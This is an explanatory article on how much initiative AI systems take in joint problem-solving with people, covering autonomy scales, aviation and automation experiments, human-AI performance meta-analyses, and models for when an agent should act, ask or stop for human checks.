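# How much initiative the AI takes in experiments on human-AI problem-solving

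## What it means for an AI to take the initiative

When a person and an AI system work on a problem together, whoever makes the next move has the initiative. A move can be starting a piece of the work, setting the plan, taking an action, or calling for a check. Some AI systems do nothing until a person asks, others offer help unprompted, and some run the whole job and come back to the person only for approval. Engineers have graded such arrangements since the 1970s, at first for undersea robots and aircraft. The question of who takes the initiative now also arises with AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps with tools such as a web browser or a file editor. Researchers compare these arrangements to learn which decisions stay with the person, what the person looks at before approving, and which of the AI's mistakes go uncaught.

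### One trip booked four ways

Suppose someone has to attend a two-day conference in Lisbon and needs a flight and a hotel on a fixed budget.

With on-request help, the traveller does the searching and occasionally asks the AI a question, such as which of three flights lands early enough for the opening session. The traveller decides what to look for, in what order, and when to pay. They check the answers to questions they framed themselves, and people who frame a question often have some idea of what a wrong answer would look like. But they can miss problems they don't think to ask about. If a strike will close the train line from the airport and the traveller never mentions trains, the AI won't tell them about the strike.

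With proactive help, the AI follows along in the browser. When the traveller opens a hotel page, the AI adds a note that another hotel is closer to the venue and that the airport line is closed on Tuesday. The traveller still makes every booking, but now also has to decide whether the note deserves attention and check a claim on a subject the AI raised. A note can correct an oversight, but a bad one interrupts the traveller and may lead to a mistake they would not have made alone.

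Joint planning begins with a draft itinerary that both the traveller and the AI can change. The traveller edits it, decides to choose the hotel themselves, and hands the flight search to the AI. The traveller therefore decides on the plan and who does what, and checks the draft and later the AI's half of the work. If the draft has the conference starting a day late and nobody notices, the hotel choice and the flight search will both be based on the wrong date.

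In AI-led solving, the traveller types one request. The AI decides the order of work, compares flights, picks a hotel, and stops before each of the two payments so the traveller can approve or reject it. The traveller checks a finished proposal, mostly from what the approval screen shows, which doesn't include the flights the AI discarded. If the AI misreads a date, the traveller can catch the mistake only if the screen shows the date and they read it.

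A designer can give the AI any combination of four jobs: starting the help, setting the plan, carrying out the steps, and deciding when to stop for the human. In proactive help, the AI starts without being asked but leaves the plan to the traveller. In AI-led solving, the AI sets the plan after the traveller starts the process. A fare monitor starts by itself but only sends a message, while an agent can carry out a plan that the traveller wrote line by line. Checkpoints need particular care because the AI decides when to stop only if it judges for itself which actions to ask about, not if the designer makes it halt before every payment.

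*An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) makes similar distinctions. It separates the authority to execute a task, to break it into sub-tasks, to initiate new tasks without an outside trigger, and to change the collaboration itself, for instance by adding participants or altering the workflow. It places approval rules separately, among the constraints that an organisation attaches to people, tasks or products. That is a reasonable way to describe a company's procedures, but it is less useful for an experiment that studies the timing of the approval check.

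### Initiative, autonomy and authority

Autonomy is how much an AI does without human involvement once it has begun. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user, and argues that developers choose this level separately from the agent's capability. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy.

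Who starts the task is a separate question. In SUPERMAN, a system under development at MIT in the late 1970s, an operator recorded a series of commands for a robot arm and pressed a button. The arm gripped a nut, turned it, pulled, and measured the resistance. High resistance meant that the nut was still on its bolt, so the arm repeated the sequence. Once the nut came free, control returned to the operator. The arm needed no help while it ran, but it worked only on nuts that someone had directed it to.

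Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, treats autonomy and initiative as separate dimensions and names a pattern for each combination. Instruction is low on both, with the person prompting, reading the reply and prompting again. Delegation combines high autonomy with low initiative. In Weiss's example, a researcher specifies a chain of tools and agents that extracts data from papers and analyses the abstracts, which then runs without human involvement until the researcher verifies the output. Assistance combines low autonomy with high initiative, as when agents inside a text editor watch for new changes and comment on the claims in them, a small task that they start themselves. Co-creation is high on both. The scheme is a design vocabulary based on reasoning and worked examples, not on an experiment, and it assumes the user is expert enough to judge the output.

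Weiss's "initiative" is also narrower than the full set of next moves, because it concerns only whether the AI waits for human input or acts on its own. This makes the AI-led Lisbon trip hard to classify. The traveller started it, which suggests Delegation, but the AI wrote the plan, which is the human's job in Delegation.

Authority is what the AI has permission to do, such as read files, send messages or spend money. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) traces the idea to a 1989 taxonomy by Riley, who rated automation on both its intelligence, meaning its relevant knowledge, and its jurisdiction to act. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) applies the idea to current agents, with levels based on how much independence an organisation allows, regardless of what the agent is capable of.

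An AI agent can have high authority but little autonomy. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores agents from one to three on twelve dimensions, including autonomy and action authority. An agent that needs a human for every action scores one for autonomy. If it can also execute full transactions, it scores three for action authority, and a single three puts the agent in the high-risk tier. Feng and colleagues describe the opposite case, an agent that can use only a calculator but works through sums all day without supervision. An action can still do harm after a human approves it. A traveller who approves a non-refundable fare, for example, can't get the money back. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats the need for approval as a matter of interaction design and reversibility as a property of the action itself.

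Researchers do not use these words consistently, which makes studies hard to compare by their titles. *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (2025) covers software in which people and programs explore data together. It uses "autonomy" to describe whether an agent acts by itself or needs an outside stimulus, which is a question about initiative. Most of the agents it covers became active only after an external trigger, although "mixed-initiative" normally means that either side can begin an action. *Terminal Is All You Need* (2026) calls coding agents that run in a text window inherently human-led because the user initiates each exchange. By that test, an agent that works for hours on one typed sentence is human-led, even if it set the plan and took every step. Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that writers apply the word "agent"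 both to a system that merely invokes tools and to one that pursues a long objective alone.

Interface research has long treated initiative as something to adjust in its own right. Eric Horvitz's *Uncertainty, Action, and Interaction* is one example, and *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) takes the same approach to generative AI. Users also seem to distinguish initiative from automation, since their survey preferences about who leads differ from their preferences about how much to automate.

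### The main scales

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people and computers could share control of remote underwater vehicles. It is the source of the ten-level scale that most later writers cite or adapt. In its familiar form, the human makes every decision and takes every action at level 1. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes within a limited time. From level 7 upward it acts first. It then always informs the human at level 7, does so only if asked at level 8, and decides whether to do so at level 9. At level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the human.

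A single level of automation for a whole job averages over its parts, so *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four stages that can each have their own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. For example, two automated travel agents could both have a middling level overall. One collects flights automatically and leaves the choice to the traveller, who may never learn that a flight is missing from the list. The other waits for the traveller to paste in some flights, then chooses and books one, so the danger is a bad choice. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge each allocation first by its effects on people's mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, on the premise that automation changes human activity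 and does not simply replace it.

Feng and colleagues start from the user's role instead. They describe one agent at five levels, keeping the model, tools, computer and request the same. The request is for a report on the economic impact of generative AI.

- As an operator, the user plans the work and the agent supports it with search queries, summaries or code completions.
- As a collaborator, the user shares planning and execution with the agent, can edit its work freely, and can take over at any point.
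- A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent plans and does most of the work. The user can ask for changes but may have no way to take control directly.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs credentials, or wants sign-off on a consequential action.
- An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch.

Placing the four Lisbon trips on these scales shows how much depends on the choice of scale.

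| Arrangement | Level in Sheridan and Verplank | Role in Feng and colleagues | Pattern in Weiss |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-request help | 2 to 4 | Operator | Instruction |
| Proactive suggestions | 2 to 4 | Operator | Assistance |
| Joint planning | Varies from step to step | Collaborator | Closest to Co-creation |
| AI-led solving with approval | 5 at each payment, higher in between | Approver, or consultant if the AI asks about preferences | Delegation by who starts, Co-creation by who plans |

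Two of the three scales group on-request help with proactive suggestions. Feng and colleagues write that the agent at their lowest level helps on request "or even proactively suggests ways it can help". This grouping makes sense for a scale of autonomy, because in both cases the agent executes nothing until the user agrees, but it hides the difference that a study of initiative needs to examine.

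The same thing happens higher up the ten-level scale. Hasan and colleagues match a "delegated executor", which only performs assigned tasks, to levels 5 and 6, and a "proactive actor", which can also break up the work and initiate sub-tasks, to levels 6 and 7. So an AI that rebooks a cancelled flight because the traveller told it to can share level 6 with one that noticed the cancellation and began rebooking unasked, as long as both allow time for a veto.

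The roles do capture a difference that the ten levels miss, which is how much thinking the human has to do when the agent stops for input. When it is time to settle the format of the report, an agent with a consultant asks what the report should achieve, and the human has to come up with an answer. An agent with an approver stops at the same point, but it proposes a casual, bulleted document and waits for approval, so the human only has to check the proposal for problems.

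Measuring an agent's level is harder than describing the levels. Feng and colleagues propose running the agent on a benchmark with no user, then gradually adding human involvement until it passes a chosen success threshold. The least involvement that suffices determines the level. This result depends heavily on capability, which they wanted to keep separate from autonomy. An agent that passes alone counts as fully autonomous, even if its developers built it to consult the user at every turn.

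### How experiments compare the arrangements

In a between-subjects experiment, each participant works under one arrangement, and the researchers compare groups. Participants can't carry habits from one condition to the next, but they differ a good deal in skill and caution, so the groups have to be large. In a within-subjects experiment, each participant tries several arrangements, and the researchers compare that person's results across them. This takes fewer people, but experience with one arrangement can affect behavior in the next. For example, someone who has just watched an AI book a trip without mistakes may approve the next booking without checking it carefully. Researchers usually vary the order of the arrangements to spread this carry-over effect evenly, but that does not remove it.

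A factorial experiment varies two or more things in every combination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people catch 70% of wrong bookings when the AI has low autonomy and waits to be asked, and 60% when it has low autonomy and starts by itself. With high autonomy, the figures are 50% and 20%. Starting unprompted then lowers the catch rate by 10 points at low autonomy and 30 points at high autonomy. The 20-point difference between those drops is the interaction, which shows how much the harm from one change depends on the other. Many published comparisons include only the two extreme conditions. In this example, such a comparison would find a fall from 70% to 20% but could not separate the effects of initiative, autonomy and their combination.

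In vignette experiments, participants judge a written scenario instead of doing the work. This gives researchers tight control, but participants never have to find the AI's mistakes. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) varies how self-directed the AI in the scenario is while holding its efficacy, generality and goal complexity constant. Even so, self-direction here includes both freedom from outside control and the AI's generation of its own goals, so autonomy and initiative rise together.

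To learn what people check, researchers plant errors in the AI's output, such as a hotel booked for the right days of the wrong month, and count how many participants notice. In programming studies, the error may be a silent defect, which the visible tests don't reveal, so participants who only run the tests will miss it. Because researchers plant the errors, they know exactly which ones participants should catch. But they also decide how common and how obvious the errors are, and the catch rate for one kind of error may not carry over to mistakes the AI makes on its own.

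Researchers then have to choose what to measure. Task success is the simplest outcome. If they measure time, they have to define it, because an AI-led booking can run for twenty minutes but take only two minutes of the traveller's attention. They usually measure workload with a questionnaire on mental effort, time pressure and frustration. Trust ratings are of little use unless researchers compare them with the AI's accuracy, since the aim is calibrated trust, which means relying on the output when it is right and doubting it when it is wrong.

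A study that reports only overall accuracy can hide differences in how people rely on an AI. If an AI makes 100 recommendations and 80 are right, someone who accepts them all judges 80 correctly. Someone who accepts 65 of the right ones and rejects 15 of the wrong ones also judges 80 correctly. The first person's 20 mistakes all come from over-reliance, while the second person catches three quarters of the AI's errors but also rejects 15 good recommendations.

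Participants may also misunderstand how much the AI will do on its own. Lassiter and Bent describe a 2026 study by Shome and co-workers in which some users misjudged when they needed to take over from an agent, and some hesitated to prompt it because they could not tell how much it would do. A participant who is confused in this way is not really working under the condition the researchers assigned.

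### Why the help itself tends to change

Changing only the AI's level of initiative usually also changes the help it gives. In the running example from Feng and colleagues, the model, tools and request stay the same, but a user in the operator role receives search queries and code completions, while a user in the observer role receives a finished report. These differ in the amount of material, its form, and the point at which an error would become visible.

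Initiative also affects the content of the AI's help, because it changes what information the AI has. A traveller's question shows what the traveller needs, whereas an unprompted suggestion rests on a guess from the open browser tab. If people do worse with unprompted suggestions, the cause could be the interruption, or simply that the guesses were poorer than the answers. An AI that leads the work has written the plan, so it can fit the hotel to the flight, which a helper that sees one question at a time can't do. A better result may then come from better information rather than from the AI being in charge.

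The effect of initiative is easier to isolate when the conditions differ in little else. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) compares assistance that people request with assistance triggered by inactivity. Even if the help is worded identically, the amount may differ, because people who never ask get none in the first condition, while people who pause get some in the second without asking. A stricter method, yoking, pairs each participant who can ask for help freely with one who receives the same help at the same moments without asking. This equalizes content, amount and timing, but the second participant gets help when it suited the first, so yoking removes the good timing that a proactive assistant is supposed to provide. An experiment that lets each assistant behave as its makers intended measures how the whole products compare, which may matter more to a manager choosing between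 them than the effect of initiative alone.

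## Earlier experiments on levels of automation

An early experiment with airline pilots changed almost nothing except who initiated the help. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 commercial pilots to reroute flights around bad weather using one of three versions of a planning tool. Every version displayed the weather and calculated fuel and arrival time for any route on the screen.

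Layton and colleagues randomly assigned thirty pilots to three versions of a route-planning tool, ten to each. The first group could only sketch routes by clicking on one navigation point after another. The second could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits. The third had both of these tools, and the computer also proposed a detour as soon as it detected a problem with the original route. The researchers trained the pilots for about an hour and a half and gave them all the same four flights in the same order.

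### Flight plans that nobody asked for

| Pilots out of 10 | Sketching only | Routes on request | Route proposed unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flight: chose the computer's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| First flight: worked out more than one kind of detour | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Third flight: worked out more than one kind of detour | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Third flight: chose the computer's poor route | 1 | 3 | 4 |

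On the first flight, from Portland to Northbrook near Chicago, all 30 pilots went north of a line of thunderstorms. The computer's route turned back towards the destination early and passed close to the forecast storm. Most pilots with computer-made routes looked at it on a map of the whole country and accepted it. The sketchers had to choose each leg, so they zoomed in on the place where the route could turn, saw how near the storm would be, and wondered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Six of the ten sketchers took a wider detour. Both routes were reasonable, but most of the other pilots showed no sign of considering the risk of a wrong forecast.

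Sketching had its own drawbacks. On the second flight, tailwinds favoured a northern detour, which 19 of the 20 pilots with computer-made routes chose. Four sketchers went south, which took about eight minutes longer and burned about 3% more fuel. Three of the sketchers never opened the wind map.

For the third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, Layton and colleagues picked weather that the computer would handle badly. Its program treated forecasts as certain, and it proposed an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that could grow together. Four of the ten pilots who saw this proposal without asking for it accepted it, although nine of the ten had worked out more than one kind of detour. Several of them looked at a western route, rejected it because of moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end, and accepted the route already on the screen. One said in the debriefing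 that he preferred the western route. Layton and colleagues think "overreliance" is too shallow an explanation, because the pilots did examine alternatives but judged the western route on a single flaw and did not think much about how uncertain the forecast was around the eastern one.

However, this is weak evidence about initiative. Layton and colleagues give no significance test for the choice of the eastern route, and an exact test comparing one pilot in ten with four in ten gives a p-value of about 0.30. The comparison that best isolates initiative is between routes provided on request and routes proposed unasked. The number of pilots choosing the eastern route differed by only one between those conditions, so most of the increase came from having computer-made routes at all.

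The help also differed in content. The automatic proposal always assumed that the pilot would accept no turbulence and no rain, which produced the eastern route. Pilots who asked for a route and allowed light turbulence and light rain got the better western one. Pilots who received automatic proposals had also already seen two good ones before the bad one, which is realistic but may have made them more trusting.

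Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer could show the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to compare them. They warn that pilots might then miss a better route that isn't on the screen.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

The pilots in that experiment did the planning throughout. In much automated work, a person watches the machine and has to take over if it fails. People often take over slowly or badly, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop performance problem. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) gives the example of a Boeing 747 whose engine was gradually failing over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated with the rudder, and the pilot did not notice the problem until the autopilot failed too.

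The problem begins when the pilot processes information less actively. A pilot flying by hand would have had to make those rudder corrections and would have had a reason to ask why they were growing. Because the autopilot was making them, the pilot's job was to watch the instruments and judge whether everything looked normal.

Watching an automated system instead of controlling it weakens situation awareness, which means noticing the relevant information, understanding it, and predicting what will happen next. Someone who only watches gets different feedback from someone in control. Their attention also tends to drift over long periods, and they are more likely to assume the system will handle everything when it is reliable.

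The person then recovers more slowly, because they have to work out what is happening before deciding what to do. The 747 stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew regained control. Over months or years without practice, people can also lose the manual skills they need to take over.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied the link between awareness and recovery by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human expertise. When the expert system failed, low awareness went together with slower decisions. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was "most likely responsible" for the loss. They were right to be cautious, since complacency and changed feedback could also lower awareness.

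Kaber and Endsley's experiment shows that better awareness of a task does not always come with better recovery when the automation fails. Thirty students tried to clear moving boxes from a screen before the boxes reached the centre. The experiment tested ten ways of dividing the work between student and computer. In some trials, the automation cut out three times, for a minute each time. In others, the experimenters froze the screen and asked the students questions about the task.

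Students understood the task better when the computer chose the strategy or shared in the choice, which Kaber and Endsley attribute to the lighter workload. But they recovered more slowly from a failure if they had been lining up targets in advance, apparently because they were attending to future targets rather than what was on the screen. When the human and computer both generated options and the computer chose between them, understanding was among the best of the ten arrangements and recovery was among the slowest. So an AI that frees people to think ahead may help them understand the work but leave them poorly prepared to take over.

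### What more automation did across 18 experiments

The results of experiments on levels of automation often conflict. Onnasch and co-workers combined 18 of these experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis, using selection criteria that Jamieson and Skraaning call reasonable. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree was higher if the machine did more within a stage of the work or took on later stages, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information.

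The meta-analysis ranked each experiment's conditions by degree of automation and used Kendall's tau to measure how closely that ranking matched the ranking of results. Tau runs from −1 to +1 and is positive when the outcome tended to rise with more automation.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
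| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance by hand after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |

More automation usually improved results while it worked and made them worse when it failed. Its effects on workload and awareness were less consistent. Rated workload fell in six experiments, rose in two and did not change in four. Awareness fell in five, rose in two and did not change in four. Endsley and Kiris's experiment had one of the clearest losses, with a tau of −0.84 for both awareness and recovery.

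The losses looked largest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. Six experiments crossed that boundary, but only two of them measured performance after a breakdown, with an average tau of −0.90. This result supports the popular design advice to keep people involved in decisions if they may have to take over. However, the researchers identified the boundary after they had the results. Designers have reason to be careful there, but the evidence for a sharp threshold is weak.

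The last row of the table covers failures in which the automation stopped completely and people did the work by hand. When the automation kept running but gave bad advice, the meta-analysis counted people's acceptance of that advice as a sign of poor awareness. An AI agent that books the wrong week is closer to the second case, so the awareness results may be a better guide to such errors than the larger losses after a breakdown. Most of the participants were also students rather than people with years of practice at the task.

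Researchers still disagree about how far such results can guide design. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experimental data can predict how people will perform with any reasonably complex system, because such systems behave in essentially unpredictable ways. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the idea of a trade-off between the benefits and risks of more automation, and argues that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others can make it more useful to designers.

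### Human-AI pairs against the better of the two

The older experiments mostly tested what happens as a machine does more. Newer studies test whether a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They used Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, so that they could analyse studies with different scoring systems together.

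On average, human-AI pairs did better than people working alone, by 0.64, but worse than the stronger partner working alone, by 0.23. The results varied a great deal between experiments, and one of the best predictors was which partner was stronger. When the person was stronger, the pair beat the person alone by an average of 0.46, but when the AI was stronger, the pair fell 0.54 short of the AI alone.

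Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and co-workers, in which the interface and the AI's accuracy (73%) were the same for different tasks. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to override the AI. The figures fit this hypothesis, but they did not test it in their meta-analysis.

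A human check on a stronger AI may lower average accuracy because the person sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one. But Vaccaro and colleagues point out that people may still be worth including if they prevent rare errors with severe consequences.

The type of task also mattered. Pairs did worse than the better partner by 0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options, but did better by an average of 0.19 when people created something open-ended, such as a text or image. The gain was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of task was. Only about a tenth of the results came from creation tasks.

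The meta-analysis is limited as evidence on initiative mainly because, in more than 95% of the systems, an AI gave input and a human made the final decision. It therefore provides a lot of evidence about advice but very little about an AI that plans the work, carries it out or decides when to stop for approval. Only three experiments divided the subtasks between human and AI in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, and the 95% confidence interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is compatible with a substantial loss or a large gain.

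People in these experiments also had few chances to learn when the AI was wrong. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions where participants learned the correct answer afterwards. A typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 trials.

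When the AI explained its output but participants got no feedback on outcomes, human-AI pairs did worse than the better partner alone by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, pairs did better by an estimated 0.30, although the uncertainty range included zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. Still, the original average does not set a fixed limit on what people can do with an AI they have used for months.

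### Which findings recent agent studies revisit

Several recent experiments with language-model agents vary who starts the help or who leads the work. Planted-error studies with these agents test whether people catch bad output, as the San Antonio flight did. Such experiments can test again whether an unrequested proposal makes people less likely to notice its flaws.

The case for an out-of-the-loop problem with agents relies more on inference from the older work. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents weakens the skills and attention that supervision requires. They report no new experiment in this position paper, but they cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also describe "approval fatigue",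 in which people stop paying close attention to repeated requests for permission.

These observations fit the older account of passive processing, but they do not show that passive processing slows recovery. To retest Endsley and Kiris's finding directly, researchers would need to give groups different amounts of control over an agent's work, make the agent fail partway through, and measure how quickly and how well each group takes over. Berger and colleagues' reanalysis also does not retest the split between stronger and weaker partners, because it uses the same experiments as Vaccaro and colleagues, none published after June 2023.

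## Models of when an AI should act, ask or stop for a check

In most of these experiments, the designers fixed in advance who would make each move. Decision models instead calculate when an AI should move, from the probability of a mistake and how bad each outcome would be. Experimenters can also use these models to decide which quantities to measure, because the best arrangement depends on those quantities.

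### Acting, asking or waiting

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) set out an influential rule using LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program Outlook. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or schedule a meeting. The estimate came from a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. Based on this estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to edit.

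Suppose p is the probability that the user wants help. If they do, acting leaves them better off than waiting by an amount B. If they don't, acting leaves them worse off by an amount C. On average, acting is better than waiting when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, or equivalently, when p is greater than C/(B + C).

For example, suppose waiting is worth 0, and acting gains 4 if the user wants help and loses 6 if they don't. If the AI can only wait or act, it should act when p, the probability that the user wants help, is above 0.6. Suppose it can also ask first, and the interruption subtracts 1 from the result. Asking then gains 3 if the user wants help and loses 1 if they don't, so its average value is 4p − 1, compared with 10p − 6 for acting.

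| Probability that the user wants help | Wait | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.6 | −5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.6 | 3 |

The AI should wait when p is below 0.25, ask when it is between 0.25 and about 0.83, and act when it is higher.

Higher stakes widen the middle range, where asking is best. If asking loses an amount *a* whatever the answer, this range lies between *a*/B and 1 − *a*/C. Doubling the stakes, so that acting gains 8 or loses 12, widens it to between 0.125 and about 0.92. The range vanishes if asking loses too much. At the original stakes, asking would never be worthwhile if it lost 3, and the AI would go back to acting when p is above 0.6 and waiting when p is below it.

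The values depend on the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted calendar window is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. It is less disruptive on a large screen, which lowers the threshold. The threshold also falls if the user is in a hurry, because failing to help is then worse. LookOut's users could set either these values or the thresholds. Horvitz also timed several users and found that they spent longer on long emails before they wanted scheduling help, so LookOut waited longer to offer help with longer emails.

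Horvitz describes a design and this timing study, but no experiment comparing the rule with a simpler one. LookOut's mistakes were also easy to correct, since the user could close the window or edit the appointment. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes such corrections in the decision. In the example above, if the user could undo an unwanted action for a loss of 1 instead of 6, acting would always beat asking. If an agent buys a non-refundable flight, by contrast, the user cannot get the money back.

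Later models extend the rule to more choices. In *Value of Information* (2026), an agent compares several questions and asks one only if the expected improvement in its final decision outweighs the burden of asking. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) allows any set of actions, without assuming they follow a fixed order from asking to acting. For instance, an assistant could prepare a draft appointment without saving it.

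An agent also has less reason to ask a question when other agents need the same person. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model several agents that each lack one piece of information, such as the longest delivery time a manager will accept. Each agent can search old records, ask the manager, or get on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. Every failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the records contain the answer, and each search finds it 60% of the time if it is there. The chance that the next search succeeds is 30% at first, 17% after one failure and 8% after two.

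An agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, because it can keep working while the manager answers. Wang and colleagues also prove that no rule that ranks each agent's question separately is always optimal, because the best order depends on all the waiting questions. Their method estimates how much the two tasks in each pair delay each other. Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the optimum and 18% to 31% below that of three common rules.

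### How often to stop for a check

An agent that fills a shopping cart or edits a photo takes many steps, and a mistake in one can spoil the steps after it. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) models when such an agent should stop and ask the user to confirm its work so far.

In an initial study, researchers watched eight people use existing agents on five tasks. When something went wrong, participants usually went through the same cycle: they compared the result with what they wanted (confirmation), searched the agent's steps for the first mistake (diagnosis), told the agent how to fix it (correction), and waited while it repeated the work from that point (redo). Seven of the eight disliked having to wait until the end to check the agent's work.

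The model assigns a time to each part of the cycle, including the confirmation required at each checkpoint. Diagnosis takes longer the further the mistake lies from the last confirmed step, and redoing takes longer the further the agent has gone since the mistake. Correction takes the same time wherever the checkpoints are, so it doesn't affect the best schedule. To get the expected time for the stretch up to the next checkpoint, the model takes each step where the first mistake could occur and multiplies the probability that it occurs there by the time to diagnose, correct and redo. It then adds these products to the confirmation time. The algorithm starts from the last step, which always has a check, and works backwards to find the schedule with the lowest expected total time.

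The agent's accuracy matters because small error rates add up. If each of 12 steps independently succeeds 95% of the time, the whole run is free of mistakes only about 54% of the time. A block of four steps is free of mistakes about 81% of the time, so a check after every fourth step usually finds nothing wrong. But it limits how much work a mistake can spoil.

In one of their simulations, Zhou and colleagues assume that a user takes 10 seconds to confirm and 3 seconds to inspect a step, and that the agent takes 10 seconds to redo a step. Suppose the agent goes wrong at step 3 of 12. With a single check at the end, the user inspects three steps and the agent redoes ten, which takes 109 seconds. With a check after every fourth step, the user still inspects three steps but the agent redoes only two, which takes 29 seconds. The two extra confirmations add 20 seconds, so the net saving is 60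 seconds. If the mistake is at step 11, the saving is only 4 seconds, and if there is no mistake, the extra checks only add 20 seconds.

The best number of checks falls as accuracy rises. In a simulated 16-step task, the model's best schedule had a check after nearly every step when steps succeeded 70% of the time or less, and only one check, at the end, when they succeeded 99% of the time. When a few steps in the middle were less reliable than the rest, the schedule had more checks there.

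This version of the model counts only time, so it would treat booking a non-refundable hotel like any other step that takes equally long to redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding other costs and mandatory checks for high-stakes actions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) likewise argues for checkpoints before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, and before actions that affect other people.

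### A test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then compared the model's schedule with a single check at the end. They recruited 48 people from a university community and simulated the agent so that its speed and mistakes were the same under both arrangements. Each participant did three kinds of task under each arrangement, with different content but the mistake in the same place, plus one trial without a mistake. One task was based on *Overcooked*, a cooking video game. The researchers varied the order of the tasks and arrangements.

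| Task | Steps | Assumed accuracy per step | Time saved by the model's schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 17.4% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 7.5% |
| *Overcooked* | 16 | 93% | 15.6% |

On average, the model's schedule cut the time per task from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, or by 13.5%. Participants spent more time confirming, but they saved more than that on diagnosis and redoing. Each confirmation was 38% shorter because there were fewer steps to consider. The schedule saved about 29% when the mistake came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but took 4.5% longer when the mistake came late. Thirty-nine of the 48 participants preferred it, seven preferred a single check at the end, and two had no preference.

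The comparison is well controlled, but the average time saving probably overstates what users would gain, because every pair of trials included a mistake. At the assumed accuracies, about a third of runs would have none, and in those the extra checks only add time. The study also measured time and preference, but not how many mistakes people caught.

The experiment also does not show that the model's exact schedule is better than a simple rule such as checking every four steps, because participants tried only one alternative. In a simulation by Zhou and colleagues, the model's schedule was only slightly faster than randomly placed checks at the best frequency. This suggests that having roughly the right number of checks matters more than where they go, at least when all the steps are equally reliable.

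### People who may choose not to check

The checkpoint model assumes that people check when the agent asks them to. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) drop this assumption in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. In their model, a worker can do a task themselves, hand it to an AI and accept the result, or hand it over and put some effort into checking the result. If they find an error, they redo the task themselves. The worker weighs success against their own effort, while the employer usually loses more from a failure and bears only part of the burden of that effort.

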